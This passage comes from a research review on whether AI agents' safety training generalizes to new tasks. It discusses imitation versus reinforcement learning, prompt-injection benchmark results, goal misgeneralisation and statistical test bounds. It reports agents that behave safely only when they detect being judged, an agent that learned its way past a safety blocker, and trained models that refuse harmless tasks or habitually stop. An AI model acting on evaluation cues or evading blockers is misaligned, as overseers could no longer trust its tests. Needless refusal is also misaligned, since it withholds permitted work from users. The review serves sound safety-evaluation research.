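In the quadcopter test, the task is to reach a target position. The students learned from their teacher's flights to 30 targets. The researchers then compared the action the student would have chosen with the teacher's at each step of the teacher's flights to 10 other targets. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and the other had trained against an adversary whose gusts could push the quadcopter with up to a fifth of its weight. The cubes stay in the same places, but the student's inputs don't include them, so it can only learn about a cube from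 a route that bends around it. It has no evidence about places where no training route passed, just as the grid demonstration in an earlier section left row D undetermined. This missing information has little to do with the complexity of safe behaviour, and it can't fully explain the results, since the gusts involve no hidden cubes and produced a larger gap.

Only the customer-records test uses language models. Its tasks come from 30 templates, 24 for training and 6 for testing, such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state. The researchers sampled the values and deliberately made many of them invalid. The teacher was GPT-5.2, whose safe version had seven rules in its instructions, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning about fake email addresses or a due date earlier than the start date. The student was Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters,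 a very small model. It never saw the rules and had to infer them from 168 recorded runs.

An action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's text exactly. That is reasonable for clicking a button, but a warning to the user is free text, so a good warning in different words counted as an error. The safe teacher's demonstrations contain about 14% more actions than the unsafe teacher's. These extra actions are presumably mostly warnings, and they make up 12% of the safe teacher's actions. The safe student's error rose by 9.5 percentage points on new tasks, so missed or reworded warnings could account for most of the rise. The published error rates don't separate missed warnings from reworded ones.

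### How far the argument reaches beyond imitation

The theorem concerns the best safe rule for each task, so any method that must find exactly that rule from a sample of tasks faces the same steep map, whether or not it uses imitation. But the experiments all use imitation, and Slutzky and colleagues say that they don't account for methods based on interacting with an environment.

I think the gap between these matters a good deal, because an agent seldom needs the best safe behaviour. It needs some behaviour that is safe enough. In the one-dimensional example with q = 0.1, suppose a student outputs the ordinary rule where the safe one belongs. On the table's scale its error is 83%. Yet its loss under the worst disturbance is only 2.5% higher than the safe rule's. Imitation error can therefore be huge where the loss of safety is slight. (The reverse can happen too, if the one action a student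 gets wrong is the fatal one.)

Training on outcomes avoids this problem because it gives credit to any safe behaviour, including a simple one that works in many tasks, such as asking the user before deleting anything. The method can then learn an easier map than the one in the theorem, but the agent asks some unnecessary questions.

How well ordinary skill carries over also matters, because Slutzky and colleagues make that comparison. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two language models in five text environments with no safety requirements, including a shop and a simulated household. Skill carried over well within an environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17 to 78. Skill hardly carried over between environments. The larger model gained an average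 of 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3 points in the other four, and training it in a grid world cut its shopping score from 29 to 10.

Poor transfer to a very different environment is therefore not evidence of a problem specific to safety. The customer-records test is more informative on this point because its new tasks used the same software as the old ones. In that test, the unsafe teacher's student lost only about one percentage point.

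### Reinforcement learning from judgements of whole runs

Two projects trained agents on safety by reinforcement learning and tested them on benchmarks from other sources. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MOSAIC. At each step the agent writes a plan, may add a separate safety check, and then either calls a tool or ends the task by calling a refusal tool. Training uses about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments from the benchmark Agent-SafetyBench. The agent attempts each task four times. Another language model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one, and nobody labels the individual steps. A win counts 1 and a tie ½, so each attempt scores between 0 and 3. Smaller reward terms encourage correct formatting and penalise long-winded turns.

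The tests included AgentHarm, which pairs malicious requests with harmless ones, and Agent Security Bench, which tests prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the user's prompt (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect). The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Model | Malicious tasks refused | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Harmless AgentHarm tasks refused |
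|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 55 → 42 | 40 → 33 | 13 → 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86 → 89 | 46 → 29 | 46 → 43 | 13 → 23 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98 → 98 | 31 → 26 | 30 → 18 | 34 → 39 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 19 → 28 | 28 → 39 | 43 → 19 |

The three Qwen models became more robust to attacks that were not in their training, but Phi-4 became less robust. Phi-4 initially refused 43% of harmless tasks. Training cut these refusals by more than half but made it miss more hazards. The models apparently learned the judge's standard for a reasonable balance between caution and permissiveness, which made the overcautious Phi-4 less cautious.

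These results come from one training run per model. In six more runs, Qwen2.5-7B refused between 75% and 94% of malicious tasks. The lowest rate is still slightly above the untrained model's 74%, but a difference of a few points in the table may be due to chance.

Results were similarly mixed on a test for privacy leaks, a kind of harm absent from the training. Qwen2.5-7B's leaks fell from 32% to 26% of runs, and it became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leaks fell from 38% to 32%, but mostly because it became less helpful. Among its helpful answers, the leak rate only fell from 42% to 41%.

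Some of what looks like learned safety may depend on which actions the agent can take. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the safety-check instructions and the refusal tool without any training. Refusals of malicious tasks rose from zero to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5, but both models then refused about a fifth of the harmless tasks.

### Checklists against demonstrations

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, used checklists in place of pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.1 invented 2,353 tasks and wrote a checklist for each, covering which tools the agent may call, what it may pass to them, what it may tell the user and whether it helps. A program checks almost every item, and the weighted total is the reward. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate safe runs by another language model. The table gives rates of unsafe behaviour in percent, so lower is better.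 (The AgentHarm column is a harm score.)

| Model and training | Agent-SafetyBench | InjecAgent (indirect attacks) | AgentHarm | Agent Security Bench (direct attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.1 | 5.5 | 52.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 43.8 | 21.9 | 8.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, checklists | 16.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 59.3 | 2.9 | 57.8 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, imitation | 38.5 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 95.3 |
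| Qwen3-14B, checklists | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, untrained | 54.7 | 0.4 | 23.6 | 69.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, imitation | 32.2 | 36.0 | 1.3 | 77.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, checklists | 40.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 69.8 |

Imitating safe runs made all three models more likely to obey instructions hidden in tool results, while the checklists nearly eliminated such failures. This is the best evidence here that imitation itself causes part of the problem. However, the comparison is confounded because the imitated runs came from a different model and went through a separate filter. Imitation also did better than the checklists on two of the four tests for GLM-4.7-Flash.

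Two of these tests were not entirely new to the models. Loye and colleagues took the names of 565 tools from Agent-SafetyBench and 112 from InjecAgent, then wrote new descriptions and code for them without using any of the test prompts. The other two benchmarks contributed no tool names. Harm on AgentHarm fell to almost nothing, but it also did after imitation, and 85% of the training tasks were harmful, so openly malicious requests seem to be easy to recognise. On the other benchmark, direct attacks still succeeded 47% to 78% of the time after training, and training made no difference to their success on GLM-4.7-Flash.

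### Training on cases and training on reasons

The studies so far label behaviour in particular tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared this with broader kinds of training, using older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training it on similar cases improved its score on that test, but not in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise other people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to roughly zero. It also helped to train the model on stories about AIs that behave well, and on documents about the constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

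The 200-cell floor suggests why reasons might generalize further than labels alone. Another hundred examples of wet cells with signs would fit "avoid wet cells" and "avoid signs" equally well, but a single label with the explanation "because it is wet" would favor the first rule. A reason identifies the feature that matters, and for a language model it can do so in words that also apply to situations unlike the example. This works only if the model acts on the reason rather than just learning to recite it. Advice, stories and documents may also cover more varied situations than test-like cases do, so the reasons may not be the only cause of any better generalization.

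Writing out the safety question before acting seems to help a model apply what it has learned. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same tasks without the separate safety check, it refused 59% of malicious tasks, compared with 87% with the check. The 59% rate was well below those of all six repeated runs. The separate check isn't necessary for every model, since Qwen3-4B used it on 0.1% of turns and did its safety reasoning within its ordinary thinking.

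The customer-records experiment can be read the same way. The teacher had the rules in its instructions, while the student had only cases. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution, and a stated rule is one such representation.

However, Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research priorities, not an experimental finding, but it comes from the company that published the encouraging result seven months earlier. The two are compatible because some training can transfer widely even if much of it doesn't.

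### Does safety survive further training?

Whether safe behavior persists through further training is a separate question from whether it transfers to new situations. A model may behave safely in new situations but stop doing so after more training, or it may keep a narrow habit without ever applying it elsewhere. Earlier work on chat models found that additional training could weaken safety training, even when the new data was harmless.

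Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested whether the effects of safety training last through later helpfulness training in four open models. Most of the 144 tasks are legitimate requests that carry a risk. In one, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without specifying the dose. One model guessed 1,500 mg before safety training but asked for the dose afterward. Language models simulate the agents' tools and score each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. For each pair of runs, training makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring one.

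The table averages Plaut's scores over the four models and two scoring models, for the setting that let training change the models more.

| Added training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |

Plaut defines persistence as the share of the safety gain that survives the second stage, measured from the model trained only on helpfulness:

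(2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48) ≈ 84%

In the opposite order, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived.

The second row casts some doubt on the headline result. Training on helpfulness alone barely changed helpfulness, which was 2.21 afterwards compared with 2.22 before, so using it as the second stage is only a mild test of whether safety persists. Plaut is sceptical that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, but has not ruled it out. The training did have some effect on models that had already had safety training, raising their helpfulness slightly from 1.48 to 1.62.

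I find the same figures more convincing as evidence of transfer. Plaut scored every model on 72 tasks kept out of its training, so the rise in safety from 1.35 to 2.39 is an improvement on new tasks. But these tasks come from the same benchmark as the training tasks, with the same kinds of risk and the same simulated tools, so the models had to generalize less far than MOSAIC's did.

Across all the training schemes, safer models were less helpful (R² = 0.77). A model can score 3 on both safety and helpfulness by looking up the missing information and then acting. The training data contained such runs, but no trained model learned to do this reliably. The models instead learned something closer to a habit of stopping or asking.

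### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the training labelled | What was new in the test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slutzky and colleagues, customer records | A safe teacher's actions in 24 tasks | 6 tasks in the same software | Exact match with the teacher |
| Plaut | Pairs of runs in 72 tasks | 72 tasks from the same benchmark | Safety and helpfulness scores |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Pairs of runs in about 2,000 tasks | Other benchmarks and a new kind of harm | Refusals, successful attacks, leaks |
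| Loye and colleagues | Checklists for 2,353 invented tasks | Other benchmarks, two with shared tool names | Harm and successful attacks |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice, documents and stories, or test-like cases | Fictional dilemmas and separate audits | Misbehaviour |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the researchers make different comparisons. Slutzky and colleagues ask whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks less well than unsafe behaviour does. The others ask whether training makes a model safer on new tasks than it was before, and the answer to both questions can be yes. Plaut tested only on held-out tasks, and the main results for MOSAIC and RUBAS also come from outside their training sets, so these results don't show how much safety was lost between trained tasks and new ones.

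Another difference is how much the safe response depends on the task. An agent can refuse any malicious request in the same way, and asking for confirmation varies little between tasks. The agent has to recognise the situation, but it doesn't have to work out a new safe procedure. By contrast, a quadcopter resisting gusts has to adjust its thrust differently for every target. This difference would explain why refusals of openly malicious requests transferred best, and why the gains so often came with needless refusals or less help. It explains the customer-records result less well, because a warning is also a simple response, although the agent had to give it immediately before the right step.

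The number of tasks probably matters too. Twenty-four templates is a small number from which to infer seven unstated rules, especially as some rules apply to only one type of record. MOSAIC, by comparison, drew on 349 environments. The models trained in the four studies with published scores above are also small, with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. They are well behind the best current systems, which may have enough general knowledge to recognise a hazard that a small model has to learn from examples.

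A simple extension of the customer-records experiment could separate some of these explanations. One student could learn from the existing demonstrations, and a second from the same demonstrations with the relevant rule written beside each warning. The researchers could score both by whether a warning came before the risky step, whatever its wording. If the second student still fell behind on new tasks, that would be much stronger evidence that the difficulty lies in safety itself.

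## Testing an agent in states that had no labels

When only some states have safety labels, a team that tests its agent on a random held-out tenth of the labelled states learns only how the agent behaves in states like those. To learn how it behaves in the unlabelled states, the team needs test cases that differ from the training data in the same ways the real unlabelled states do.

### Holding out whole regions, hazards and tasks

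A team can create such cases from labels it already has by withholding them in blocks. Suppose a delivery robot has labels from five rooms. The team trains it five times, leaving out a different room each time, and tests each version in the room it had no labels for. It then does the same with types of hazard (one version never gets a label on stairs) and with tasks. Leaving out a room tests whether the robot recognises familiar hazards in new surroundings. Leaving out a type of hazard is a much harder test, because the robot must avoid something that nothing in its training marked as dangerous.

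*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes both easy and hard tests. It treats the simulated runners as the easier case. They are tested at target speeds that were skipped in training, but a skipped speed can lie between two trained ones, so the agent may only have to interpolate. In the navigation tasks, the agent trains with obstacles and goals near the centre and then faces a different arrangement.

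Test cases also have to stay out of training. A simulator generates its random roads from numbers called seeds, and if test seeds overlap with training seeds, the agent may be tested on roads it trained on. The driving experiments in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) needed a correction for a leak of seeds.

### Perfect on a thousand maps

An agent can behave dangerously even in unseen cases of a familiar kind. In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) generated maps of five by five cells, each with walls, one lava cell and one goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, -1 for entering the lava, and 0 if it did neither within 50 steps. In the harder version, the agent saw only three by three cells at a time and uncovered the map as it moved.

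The agents trained with DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) on up to 1,000 maps and were then tested, with no further learning, on new maps from the same generator. With 1,000 training maps, they were nearly perfect on those maps but still sometimes walked into the lava on new ones, even though lava looked the same and had the same effect in every map and only the layout differed.

Two modifications reduced catastrophes, even with few training maps, but did not eliminate them. One averaged the action values of nine networks started from different random weights. In one recorded case, a single network gave the step into the lava the highest value, but the average did not. The other modification added a blocker like the one in the Atari experiments, but it was trained on whether each action had ended in lava rather than on a person's decisions. It rejected any action it rated more than 50%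 likely to be catastrophic.

The researchers then moved to CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They trained groups of five agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. This time, averaging the agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. In a post about the study, OATML, the Oxford research group behind it, suggests that this is because a jump into lava takes about five steps, and averaging can make the choices at successive steps inconsistent. This doesn't matter in the small maps, where each move takes effect at once.

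The group's disagreement was still useful as a warning, because adding the spread of the five agents' value estimates to their average gave better predictions of an imminent catastrophe. The gain was clearest with only 10 training levels and a prediction one step ahead, and smaller with more levels or a ten-step window. This limits its practical value, since OATML notes that the agent cannot change where it lands once it is in the air. A warning one step before the lava is therefore too late for the agent or a human supervisor to correct a bad jump.

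Later studies of uncertainty as a safeguard had mixed results. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, built an agent, CARL, that uses uncertainty to plan. It learns from varied simulations how its environment may respond, then avoids plans that could end in catastrophe. CARL had fewer failures and higher rewards than rival methods in driving, balancing, running and object-handling tasks. Unlike the agents in the 2019 study, it keeps adapting in the new environment.

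*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert. Across 19 environments, no method came first in more than three. Handing over at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods were scored on reward minus a penalty for using the expert, so the results don't show which would prevent the most catastrophes. They do suggest that a team should compare any uncertainty signal with random requests for help before relying on it.

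### Two counts for every test

With more than 100 training maps, the agent in Kenton and colleagues' study solved fewer new maps with the blocker than without it, probably because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. This drawback was visible because they reported the number of maps solved separately from the number of catastrophes.

*Seeing Before Colliding* contains a more extreme case. On unseen tracks in a racing task, a standard safe-learning agent had catastrophes in 2% of episodes, compared with 8% for the paper's method. But the standard agent earned a reward of about 0.1, down from about 40 in training, because it hardly moved.

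One remedy is to fail an agent that ends every episode early. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) does this by counting an episode as failed if the agent either misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. This is a good rule for accepting or rejecting a finished agent, but a team that wants to improve one also needs to know which error it made. Missed hazards call for more labels on hazards or a better sensor, while needless prohibitions call for more labels on safe states.

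Missed hazards and needless prohibitions need separate test cases. To test for missed hazards, the team should put the hazard on a shortcut that earns more reward, because an agent with no reason to go near the hazard will pass even if it hasn't learned to avoid it. To test for needless prohibitions, the team should make a safe but unlabelled action the only good way to finish the task. Each count should also have its own denominator, so that thousands of easy safe states don't hide a few missed hazards.

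When an agent fails, the team also has to find the decision that caused it. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) train a network on successful demonstrations to output a number that falls steadily on the way to the goal and is negative in unsafe states. They then run an agent on new tasks and flag each state where the number breaks this pattern. Agents with fewer flagged states solved more of the new tasks. Like the agent, the network learns from a few tasks, so a flag suggests where to look for a mistake but doesn't prove there is one.

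### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also fail a test while acting competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the goal its training rewarded.

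In every training level, "go right" and "go to the coin" led to the same place, so the agent earned the same reward for either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and *CoinRun* (2023) both reproduced the result. The *CoinRun* agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the displaced coin in 59% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a program that moves and jumps to the right at random. A test for a particular goal or prohibition therefore needs a baseline that ignores it.

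In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent was trained in a small world where the goal and some lava never moved. Its policy was a readable decision tree, which showed that the agent had learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava. It had not learned to find the goal or to get around lava in its way. Tests in the original world could not reveal this, but tests with the goal and lava in new positions did. After training on varied layouts, the agent solved them.

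To find such errors before deployment, a team can list the cues that occur together in its labelled data and build test cases where one appears without the other, such as wet cells without signs and dry cells with them. It helps to change one thing at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept a maze's walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved only the cheese, which gave them 122 test levels and a map of the positions where the agent went wrong.

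Guessing which cue an agent has learned is unreliable. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed colour rather than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in its mazes. That study tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including a colour and two shapes absent from training. A single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, predicted an agent's preference in about 90% of the others. A team could use such scores to decide which combinations to test next, but a 10% error rate is too high to justify skipping a test for a serious hazard.

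The same study found that agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first. A test should therefore include cues from earlier stages of training, even if the latest labels don't cover them.

Once a test has exposed the wrong cue, the usual repair is to add cases that separate the cues to the training data. The number needed varies:

| Environment | Training data that led to much better generalisation |
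|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | coin in a random place in 2% of levels |
| CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization* | coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level |
| Cheese usually in the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | cheese elsewhere in about 10% of levels |
| Cheese usually on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | cheese and dish apart in about 1% of levels |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the 10% to 1% by training more often on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. The method needs a reliable estimate of that best score. In a harder game with keys and chests, a poor estimate made one version of the method do worse than ordinary training. The team needs new test cases after any repair.

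An agent that has learned the wrong goal could do less damage if it asked for help in time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the CoinRun agent consult an expert when it was uncertain about its next action. The agent asked mostly after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random worked better because some of the requests came early enough to help.

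They then trained two helpers directly on the test levels to learn what good timing looks like. The helper that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The helper that saw only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges. The agent's features apparently did not represent the coin, so no threshold on the agent's own uncertainty could have made it react to a misplaced coin. A test of an uncertainty signal should record both whether and when a warning comes.

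### Running the agent with its filter on and off

If the agent has a mask or a safety filter, the team should test it on the same held-out cases with that protection on and then off, in a simulator or with a person ready to stop the agent. The first test measures the safety of the whole system, and the second measures what the policy would do where the filter misses a hazard. The results can differ greatly, as they did for the drones and robot teams trained behind filters.

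A third run is closer to what partial labels produce. The team disables the filter for one type of hazard, such as stairs, and leaves the rest in place. If the robot still avoids stairs, its policy has learned something about them. To test whether the robot's caution extends to hazards the filter has never covered, the team also has to leave stairs out of the filter during training.

The team should also trace each failure back to the last decision that could have prevented it. A filter that detects only the final step before the harm, like Kenton and colleagues' blocker, may look faulty at that step when the real gap is at a much earlier decision.

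### Whether the agent can tell where the labels are

An agent may behave well only where it can tell that somebody is judging it. Langlois and Everitt's agent, for example, cheated in reality but not in the supervisor's simulation. When only some states are labeled, an agent might tell from a camera's indicator light or the owner's presence that it is being judged.

A team can test for this with matched pairs, which present the same situation once with the cue that accompanied labels in training and once without it. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the agent acts unsafely only without the cue in 12 and only with the cue in 2. If the cue made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time, so the team should suspect that the agent has learned to use the cue. Comparing labelled rooms with unlabelled ones would not show this, because the rooms differ in other ways.

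The team can remove the cue from the agent's inputs if the cue has no bearing on safety, but it can only vary or remove the cues it thinks of. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) deal with the remaining gap by assuming that, whatever has happened beforehand, the agent is no more likely to succeed at a dangerous step in deployment than in the test. Their bounds on dangerous behaviour hold under this assumption, but they stress that the test does not check it.

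### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test episodes without a violation. If its true rate of violations per episode is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For N clean episodes,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

so the bound for 3,000 episodes is about 0.1%. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives this formula when there are no failures and also works when there are some.

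If only 60 of the episodes entered the unlabelled region, the other 2,940 provide no evidence about what happens there. With no violations in the 60, the upper bound on the probability of a violation in an episode that enters the region is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 5%. One violation among the 60 would raise the bound to 7.7%.

Both bounds can be correct, because the agent entered the region in only 2% of the test episodes, and 2% of 5% is 0.1%. If the deployed agent enters the region in half of all episodes, the test data are consistent with a violation rate as high as about 2.5% from that region alone. Drug safety reviewers face the same issue with groups of patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the 3/n rule to each age group or gender separately.

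Lowering the bound for the region to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean episodes that enter it. If 60 in every 3,000 episodes enter the region, the team would have to run about 150,000 episodes. Starting episodes at the edge of the region would require far fewer, but the test is only representative if the agent starts with much the same speed, load and recent history as when it arrives there in deployment.

The formula also requires independent episodes. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new random noise for each one. If a team runs 100 episodes on each of 30 floor plans, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given plan, the team has effectively tested only 30 cases. Even if all 3,000 episodes are clean, the bound for a new floor plan is 9.5%.

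Violations that nobody notices aren't counted either. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that when a study reports no harms, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the robot's sensors detect only half of its collisions, the 5% bound for the region becomes about 10%.

A low violation rate can still add up over many episodes. At 0.1% per episode, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 episodes is 63%. Retries also matter if the harm takes several steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps and a test in which the agent fails ten times at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results give 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support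 that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

Clean episodes can't show that a robot will avoid a hazard that was absent from the test, no matter how many there are. If the building's owner installs a glass door next month, the old episodes give no bound on how often the robot will hit it. The team has to add glass doors to its tests, or at least check that the robot stops for unfamiliar objects.

The bound also applies only to the tested agent. If the agent goes on learning, as the one in Road Runner did until it got past its blocker, the old episodes come from a different policy. A team can freeze the policy after testing or test each new version, but repeated tests need a higher confidence level. With ten versions and a separate 95% test for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 40%. Testing each version at 99.5% keeps that chance to 5% or less, but the bound for 3,000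 clean episodes rises to about 0.18%.

This correction assumes that each version is tested on fresh cases. An agent that adjusts itself in response to its test results can start to overfit to the test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) develops pass-or-fail bounds for agents that reuse their benchmarks this way.
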